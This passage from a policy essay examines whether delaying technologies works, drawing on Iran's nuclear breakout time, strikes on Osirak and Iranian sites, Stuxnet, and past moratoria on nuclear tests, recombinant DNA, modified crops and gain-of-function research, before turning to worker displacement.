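(These figures assume one unit per machine a year and no time lost rearranging machines. The waste from natural uranium is 0.35 percent uranium-235, and the waste in each later row is as enriched as the starting material in the row above.)

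Nearly all the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches 60 percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 20 percent means removing about 965 of the other 993, reaching 60 percent means removing another 23, and reaching 90 percent means removing only 4 more.

The deal also let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent. Using it would have saved about two months, but rearranging the centrifuges and replacing broken ones would have taken time, so a year was a reasonable round figure for how long Iran would have needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

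### How much warning is enough?

Breakout time is useful only in comparison with how long other governments need to respond:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Like Mosca's inequality for encryption, this compares the time until a danger arrives with the time needed to deal with it. Heinonen estimated that if Iran did not try to hide a violation, inspectors would notice it within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did hide it, inspectors might have to rely on samples from its plants. The first results would take at least two months, and taking repeat samples and getting Iran's explanations would take at least another month.

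Suppose governments then need two months to agree on a response and four months for it to work (both figures are invented). They would need breakout to take about seven months if it is open and at least nine if it is concealed. A breakout time of 12 months is long enough in both cases, but three months is too short even for an open breakout. If breakout takes a week, Iran could have a bomb's worth of material before inspectors noticed.

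Critics say the breakout time calculation describes an unlikely event. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that producing material for one bomb would not be much of an achievement. A government that wanted several would need longer. It might also use a secret plant, which American intelligence agencies considered more likely, and a calculation based on known centrifuges is of little use in that case. Breakout time also measures how quickly a state could produce the material, though its leaders may have no intention of doing so.

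### Iran's year of warning

In 2013 Iran's breakout time was two to three months. American negotiators were told to lengthen it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The 2015 deal was to limit centrifuges for 10 years, and enrichment and uranium stocks for 15.

These expiry dates, or sunsets, caused much of the argument over the deal. Critics said Iran could obey the limits while improving its centrifuges, then expand enrichment when the limits expired. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a research group in Washington, studied a confidential Iranian enrichment plan and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

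Supporters replied that the deal was meant to make breakout harder and less attractive, since nobody could make it impossible. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that the limit on stocks would outlast the limit on centrifuges, and that inspectors would monitor the centrifuge programme until the twentieth year. Even a breakout time of four months would have been longer than Iran's before the deal. But by then Iran would have had better machines, and sanctions would have been lifted for years. The dispute was partly about whether Iran's leaders would still want the option of a bomb when the limits expired, which nobody could know in 2015.

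President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps, and stopped carrying out its commitments altogether in February 2021.

| Date | Iran's position | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Before the interim deal | 2 to 3 months |
| January 2016 to May 2019 | Keeping to the 2015 deal | About 12 months |
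| February 2020 | Exceeding some limits | 3.8 months |
| May 2024 | Holding a stock of 60 percent enriched uranium | About 1 week |
| November 2026 | Stock and surviving centrifuges unverified | Unknown |

The 2020 estimate comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), and the 2024 estimate from the institute's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). The institute had not expected breakout time to fall to four months until the deal's thirteenth year, but it did so in the fifth. Negotiators wanted to keep a year of warning for a decade, but it lasted less than three and a half years. Because the deal collapsed before the sunsets, its history can't show who was right about them.

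### The strikes and the missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined before the campaign ended on 24 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

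Officials disagreed about how much time the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had gained. Trump said the sites had been obliterated. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the director of the CIA said that rebuilding would take years. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

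These estimates partly measure different things. Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges, and rebuilding an industry of that size would take years. But enriching one bomb's worth of uranium from 60 percent takes only about 62 units of separative work. Heinonen rates the more advanced IR-2m centrifuge at 5 units a year, so 200 of them could do it in a little over three weeks once they were running. The time gained therefore depends heavily on whether Iran can still reach the 60 percent uranium and has a small number of working centrifuges.

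The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) thinks Iran probably moved part of the stock into tunnels at Isfahan before the attack. The day before the bombing began, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

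A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States and Israel struck more nuclear sites before the fighting ended in April. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes that the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after the war began. In September the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran said routine inspections were impossible under continuing aggression, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

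Inspectors have since returned to the undamaged Bushehr power station. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that they had inspected no other site in the previous quarter. The highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for.

Bombing a plant can lengthen breakout time, but a breakout takes longer to detect once inspectors are gone. If the strikes on Iran added six months to breakout time and a year to detection time, other governments would have less useful warning than before. Nobody outside Iran has enough information to say whether that has happened.

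### Did bombing Osirak delay Iraq's bomb?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as many as 15 years. Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and inspectors dismantled its programme afterwards.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter argues that the raid on the Osiraq reactor gained little time because the reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb. Estimates of the plutonium it could produce ranged from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and a bomb needed at least 5. Making enough for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, with French technicians constantly on site. If they had noticed, France could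 have stopped supplying fuel.

After Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from detention to work on a secret programme, which he eventually ran. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. By August 1990 the programme had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000.

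The best argument for the Osirak raid is that it forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which proved harder than Iraq expected. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts that this route was slower, but finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and that a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, cites an Iraqi scientist's account that Saddam had ordered a weapon in 1979, before the raid.

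The Gulf War then interrupted that programme. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Iraq would invade Kuwait nine years later, so the outcome is weak evidence that the raid was a good plan.

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) studied attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 and found that some had hindered the target's nuclear programme. Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each hit a programme that was concentrated in one place and relied on foreign help. Iran, by contrast, had scattered its facilities and could rebuild them with its own experts. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces missed important Iraqi sites because they didn't know where the sites were.

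The effect of an attack also depends on how far a country's nuclear programme has developed. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already make its own material may try harder to get a bomb. Syria fits the first description, and had not rebuilt its reactor when its government fell in 2024. Iran fits the second, although it isn't publicly known whether the attacks have made its leaders more determined.

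### Stuxnet

Sabotage can slow a programme without an open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. In a year, those machines could have done about a fifth of the enrichment work needed for one bomb, assuming one unit of separative work each.

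Two assessments of the Stuxnet worm suggest that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme only briefly, if at all. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused at best a "temporary slow-down". The stock might have grown faster without the worm, so this growth doesn't show that Stuxnet had no effect. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) considers the evidence of damage inconclusive and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran overall.

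### Supply or motive?

Export controls are supposed to gain more time than sabotage, as officials hoped they would with missiles. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that they no longer do so reliably. He studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries had succeeded with few technical staff and resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

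Export controls may delay a badly organised nuclear programme by years but a well-run one by very little. Several governments that wanted a bomb were not very good at building centrifuges. Pakistan used Dutch designs, and then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya bought thousands of components but never had a working enrichment plant.

Motives matter once a state has the technology. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) observes that over five decades most states able to make the material for a bomb have delayed building one or chosen not to. Researchers agree less about how to influence these states. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) finds that offers of lasting cooperation have the best prospects, and that some of the best-known coercive policies are the most likely to backfire. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions work better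 than they seem to, because a state that fears them may never start a programme. Such successes are harder to see than the well-known cases of states that defied the threat.

### When delay becomes abandonment

A delay can prevent a bomb altogether if the government changes its mind before finishing one. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that it gives up, the chance that it does so within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The chance over one year is only 5 percent, so a brief setback such as Stuxnet adds little to the chance of preventing a bomb.

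The method of delay can also change the yearly chance that a country abandons its programme. Suppose a country is five years from a bomb and has a 5 percent chance each year of abandoning the programme, or 23 percent over the five years. An attack adds five years but makes the leaders more determined, so the yearly chance falls to 2 percent. The chance of abandonment over the full ten years is then 18 percent, so the attack has postponed the bomb but made the country more likely to get one eventually.

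Seven well-known programmes give a rough test of the 5 percent figure. The starting dates are approximate, because governments seldom announce such decisions.

| Country | Programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1970 to 1976 | Gave up under American pressure |
| Taiwan | 1967 to 1988 | Gave up under American pressure, after an earlier halt |
| Brazil | 1979 to 1990 | A civilian president closed the military's secret programme |
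| South Africa | 1974 to 1989 | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Libya | 1970 to 2003 | Gave up in return for better relations with the West |
| Pakistan | 1972 to 1998 | Tested a bomb |
| North Korea | 1980 to 2006 | Tested a bomb |

Countries abandoned nuclear weapons programmes five times in about 138 years of effort, or 3.6 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of abandonment over ten years would be about 31 percent. These cases are not a random sample, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. The rate also varies greatly between countries and from year to year.

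In 1976 South Korea, which depended on American protection, dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance. Taiwan halted its work in the 1970s under similar pressure but later resumed it in secret. The halt had delayed the programme enough that Taiwan still had no bomb in 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence. The United States then made Taiwan close its research reactor, which ended the programme.

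The military government that began Brazil's secret nuclear programme left power in 1985. Brazil has given up trying to build a bomb, but it still enriches uranium for power stations, so it keeps much of the ability to make one.

South Africa had its first nuclear device by about 1979. Ten years later the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and a new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end the country's isolation. If the first device had taken ten years longer, South Africa would probably never have built one. But South Africa then dismantled its bombs, which shows that a country can give up weapons it already has, although no other country has dismantled an arsenal it built itself.

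Political change in Pakistan made no difference to its nuclear programme. In 1977 the army overthrew Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who had started the programme, and every later government continued it. They wanted a bomb because of India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it two years later, because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

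North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years under a 1994 agreement with the United States. During that time it kept the same ruler and enemies, and it secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

Libya's experience may have made other states less likely to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of Western air strikes. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

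## Did past moratoria change how the technology arrived?

Unlike the governments that tried to slow Iran and Iraq, people in a moratorium pause their own work, either by agreement or because their government makes them. Scientists and governments have paused nuclear tests, genetic engineering, modified crops and experiments on dangerous viruses. In 1952 a group of American advisers also proposed a moratorium for the hydrogen bomb.

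To judge what a moratorium achieved, we need to know how long the work stopped, what people did with the time, which rules for later use changed, and whether those rules would have changed without the moratorium. The last question is the hardest to answer because none of these cases has a comparison group as good as RNA interference research was for stem cell research.

### Postponing the first hydrogen bomb

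A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb alone. President Truman approved work on one in January 1950, and American scientists planned to test a device on 1 November 1952. In the spring of 1952, the State Department appointed five consultants on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list them as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory; Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research; Allen Dulles of the CIA; and the heads of a college and a foundation.

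The panel proposed postponing the test and seeking an agreement that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would test a hydrogen bomb. Neither country could be sure that its bomb worked without testing it, and the other country could detect such a large explosion from abroad. The agreement would therefore not need inspectors, whom the Soviet Union had always refused to admit. But it had to come before the first test, because afterwards one country would know how to build the bomb.

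The consultants also expected an American test to help the Soviet programme by proving that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and they thought Soviet scientists might learn about the design from the debris. They believed the United States could safely wait because it had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviet Union would use the delay to catch up and then break the agreement. In October the secretaries of state and defence rejected the proposal, and Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal, and the test went ahead on schedule.

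McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, wrote about the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought the best opportunity had come in October 1949, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested that countries pledge not to develop the bomb. Nobody asked them to elaborate, and Truman later approved the programme in a seven-minute meeting. Bundy thought that by 1952 the test had too much support to stop. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted an agreement, and David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thinks it unlikely. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

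The United States would probably have lost little by postponing one test for a few months to make the Soviet Union an offer. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to catch up. Bundy found the technical argument persuasive, but thought that a president who had decided alone to stay out of the race would have suffered severe political damage once the Soviet Union appeared to succeed. That objection applies much more strongly to giving up the bomb unilaterally than to a short delay.

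Historians also disagree about what Soviet scientists learned from the fallout of the American test. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that it may have shown them that the fusion fuel had to be strongly compressed. Others think Soviet equipment was not good enough to detect this. If the fallout did reveal it, postponing the American test would also have slowed the Soviet programme, because Soviet scientists could not have learned from the test until later.

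### The nuclear test pause of 1958

A few years after Bush and Oppenheimer had wanted to prevent one new weapon, public alarm about fallout led governments to consider banning all nuclear tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop if the United States and Britain did. According to the National Security Archive, the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. President Eisenhower and the British and Soviet leaders agreed to hold a conference of experts on detecting secret tests, and Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October. All three countries carried out extensive tests in the weeks before that date. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

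Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how the negotiations became stuck on underground tests. Governments could detect tests in the air or the sea by their sound, radio waves or debris. A deep underground test leaves only seismic waves, which also come from earthquakes. When the experts met in Geneva in July 1958, they had data from just one fully contained underground test. They still agreed on a plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, which they thought could identify 90 percent of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

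New American tests that October undermined the agreement. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator said the network would be that reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could weaken the signal up to 300-fold by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity.

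If monitoring posts could not identify an event, inspectors would have to visit the site. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later 8 to 10. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, because his government feared that inspectors would spy. The two sides never agreed on a number. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

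Besides weak detection, a complete test ban faced political opposition in the United States. Richards and Zavales think the Senate would probably have rejected one even if the two sides had agreed on inspections. American military chiefs supported the limited treaty only on the condition that extensive underground testing continue.

### How seismologists learned to check a test ban

The dispute over detection led to more funding for seismology. In March 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended raising annual spending on the field from about $0.7 million to about $18 million. The US government provided the money through Project Vela and built a worldwide network of about 125 standardized seismic stations.

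But according to Richards and Zavales, the greatest improvements came from monitoring underground tests after 1963. Seismologists needed explosions to study, and the pause had stopped them. One example is how they converted the magnitude of a seismic event into the size of an explosion. In 1960 the United States proposed allowing underground tests below magnitude 4.75. American experts were using the formula

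m = 3.9 + (2/3) × log Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. On this formula, magnitude 4.75 means about 19 kilotons. Later tests showed that the answer depends on the rock.

| Estimate | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American experts, about 1960 | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada test site, published in 1981 | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | About 10 kilotons |
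| Main Soviet test site, published in 1992 | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The proposed limit would therefore have been about four times stricter for the Soviet Union than for the United States, although neither government knew it.

The method for telling explosions from earthquakes also changed. In 1958 the experts planned to look at which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas an earthquake should first move it down at some. But background vibrations often hid the first movement. During the 1960s seismologists found a better test, which compared waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. When the interior waves were equally strong, earthquakes in and around Nevada produced surface waves more than six times as large as explosions did.

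By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for nuclear tests, but the true number was close to zero. Research had made a comprehensive test ban verifiable, but governments did not conclude the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996, after the Cold War had ended and political change had made them want it.

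The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), now runs 307 of a planned 337 facilities, which can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a tenth of the 5-kiloton limit the experts had hoped for in 1958. Even testing in a cavity no longer offers much protection from detection. The National Academies estimate that in most of the northern continents, a country using one would have to keep the explosion below 1 kiloton to have a 90 percent chance of avoiding detection.

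Very small tests are still hard to identify. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the signal. China denies it. The CTBTO's monitoring network recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but the organization says they were far too weak to determine the cause. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but it still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to the accusations against China and Russia.

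The United States would probably have paid for some of this research even without a moratorium, because it wanted to know about foreign weapons. But the negotiations made the work more urgent, and the Berkner panel was a direct response to them.

The pause also had drawbacks. A 1958 American working group, whose conclusions the U.S. State Department has published, warned that the effect on weapons laboratories would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether staff thought it was permanent. American laboratories could not buy cable for future tests, while Soviet scientists prepared for their own. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, an American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Richards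 and Zavales conclude that the 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually copied the combined, or recombinant, DNA in *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The scientists also urged caution with DNA from animals. The pause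 was to last until the hazards were better understood or there were ways to stop the molecules spreading. Berg's group asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The scientists who called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 acknowledged that they had almost no evidence of harm. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could yet do the experiments.

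About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the general pause, which had lasted seven months, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, although they still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The NIH published detailed guidelines 16 months later, in June 1976.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building with airlocks. They also required weakened bacteria for some experiments. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients missing from the human gut and died in the presence of bile, so an accidental escape would be much less likely to cause an infection. The strain took much longer to develop than expected, and the NIH did not approve it until December 1976.

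Scientists then tested some of the dangers they had feared. NIH researchers in a high-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice did not become infected. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

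The early NIH rules on recombinant DNA were correctable in Collingridge's sense. They were stricter than necessary, but researchers discovered this within a few years and the NIH could change them without a new law. Research on tumour viruses still suffered, because tight restrictions on it lasted for years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium, came to regret it.

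The rules also affected who made the first products. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a British military laboratory because its experiment required the highest level of containment. The biotechnology company Genentech faced looser requirements because it built the gene from chemicals, and it produced human insulin first.

Some rules would probably have come without the letter. In 1973 scientists had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the public was becoming worried. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them. The letter probably led to earlier and more uniform rules than if each city had written its own.

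Critics such as the historian Susan Wright and the scholar Sheila Jasanoff argue that the Asilomar organisers defined the problem too narrowly. The meeting focused on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. It also gave little attention to commerce, although Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Both inventors had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, and one of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, so companies followed them voluntarily.

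Leaving weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar was a serious omission. In 1974 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly used modern biology to develop biological weapons. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have exposed it. But the moratorium's success shows only that scientists can restrain experiments they want to do safely, not that a moratorium can restrain a government that wants to cause harm.

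### Europe's stop on modified crops

By the late 1990s, farmers were growing crops made with recombinant DNA. In Europe, public trust in food regulators had fallen after the outbreak of mad cow disease, and many people did not want modified food. The European Union approved no new modified crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required this pause. In June 1999, France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing where they came from.

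The EU adopted those rules in 2003. Companies must pass on information about modified ingredients at each stage of the supply chain and keep records for five years. Food needs a label if more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient comes from an approved modified crop, even if nobody could detect the modification in the finished product, as with refined oil. Meat and milk from animals that ate modified feed need no label.

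Some of this would have happened anyway. The EU had required labels on some genetically modified foods since 1997, and the European Commission had proposed stricter rules for approvals before the moratorium began. But the five governments' refusal gave the other governments a strong reason to agree to full tracing.

The EU's moratorium had little effect on the spread of genetically modified crops elsewhere. By ISAAA's count, the area planted with them worldwide grew from 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which grew most of them, complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

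The EU met the exit condition the five governments had stated, but it still rarely approved modified crops for growing. The only one that EU farmers grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the stop. The Commission approved a starch potato in 2010, but its maker withdrew it from Europe two years later. Governments have usually failed to reach the large majority needed to approve or reject a crop, which leaves the decision to the Commission. The Commission approves many crops for import as food and animal feed, but has been reluctant to let farmers grow them against the wishes of most governments. Since 2015, countries have also been able to opt out of growing approved crops, and 17 of the 28 members at the time did so.

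The missing rules were therefore not the only reason for opposition. Labels let people avoid modified food, but sceptical governments still did not allow farmers to grow modified crops. Anyone who proposes a moratorium with an exit condition should ask whether its supporters would accept the technology once the condition is met.

### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous, which is one kind of gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams showed they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work could help people recognise a coming pandemic, while critics feared a laboratory accident could start one.

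In October 2014, after several accidents at American government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The NIH stopped 21 projects, but later exempted ten of them. Some researchers had complained that the pause halted useful work, such as developing mice in which to test MERS treatments. The government also asked scientists working without federal money to pause, but did not require them to.

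The pause lasted three years and two months. The government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board used it to recommend closer review of a small class of experiments. But the study had few reliable records of laboratory accidents, and its estimates of how likely an accident was to start a pandemic were very uncertain. The government could have used the pause to set up a better reporting system, which might have reduced that uncertainty.

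In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause and introduced a review process. Funding agencies would refer a proposal to a panel if they expected the research to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. The panel would judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

Critics thought this review was weak. It covered only research that the department funded, and projects reached the panel only if the agency that wanted to fund them referred them. The panel saw only a handful of projects in its first five years. The department did not publish the panel's membership or reasoning, and in 2019 *Science* revealed that the panel had approved two bird flu projects without a public announcement. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,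 found that the department had not defined clearly enough which experiments needed review.

It is also unclear how much the pause contributed. The department had introduced a special review for some bird flu experiments in 2013, so the 2017 rules extended an existing approach to more viruses. The pause probably sped up the extension.

In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. He also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. That summer the NIH told researchers to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Unlike the 2014 pause, this one interrupted a stronger review system before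 anyone could learn how well it worked.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Length of the stop | Use of the time | Later change | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hydrogen bomb test, 1952 | None | None | None | Not applicable |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961 | Almost 3 years | Negotiations and research on detection | Most tests moved underground after 1963, and governments agreed a checkable full ban in 1996 | Partly, because governments wanted to monitor foreign tests |
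| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976 | 7 months, but longer for some experiments | A conference, safety rules and weakened bacteria | Containment matched to risk, relaxed after a few years | Probably, but later and less uniformly |
| Modified crops in Europe, 1998 to 2004 | About 5½ years | New laws | Labelling and tracing | Partly, because reform had begun |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 | 3 years and 2 months | A risk study and advisory meetings | Review before funding | Partly, because bird flu experiments already had one |

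These moratoria changed the rules for each technology more than its date of arrival. Nuclear weapons and modified crops kept spreading, and the first medicine made with recombinant DNA arrived within a few years. The net delay in each case was probably short, though nobody has measured it.

Delay was most useful when people could study the danger directly. Seismologists needed underground explosions to study, and the NIH settled some fears about recombinant DNA by doing a restricted experiment in a secure laboratory. A complete stop can prevent this kind of learning. But officials had three years during the gain-of-function pause and still did not collect the accident records they needed.

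Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not a random sample, because people are more likely to remember moratoria that changed something. Suppose that 10 out of 20 moratoria led to lasting changes, and that writers remember eight of those but only two of the others. Anyone who studied only the remembered cases would put the success rate at 80 percent instead of 50 percent. Advocates can make this bias worse by choosing examples that suit them. The 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause listed gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had paused, but did not mention that critics thought little of the review that followed.

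Failed proposals are also harder to find. Historians can study the hydrogen bomb proposal because its papers survived, even though Lovett suggested destroying them. Other officials may have turned down similar proposals without leaving any record.

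## Does a slower arrival help workers and institutions adjust?

Past moratoria gave researchers time to study a danger. A slower arrival can also help the workers a technology displaces, even if it eventually replaces all the same jobs, because people can retire, retrain and move only so fast.

Suppose that 100,000 people work in an occupation that machines will take over completely, and that 5,000 of them retire or find other work each year once employers stop hiring. If machines take over 5,000 jobs a year, the change takes 20 years and employers lay off no one. If machines take over 20,000 jobs a year, it takes five years and employers lay off 75,000 people.

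Workers can be very slow to leave threatened jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that American workers left routine jobs threatened by automation at 2.7 percent a year, and jobs threatened by Chinese imports at 1.8 percent. At those rates, half the workers would have left after about 26 years in the first case and 39 in the second. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that adjustment is slowest when a technology needs skills very different from those used elsewhere in the economy. Older workers then seldom move, and the workforce changes mainly as young people enter it.

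### What happens to people who lose their jobs

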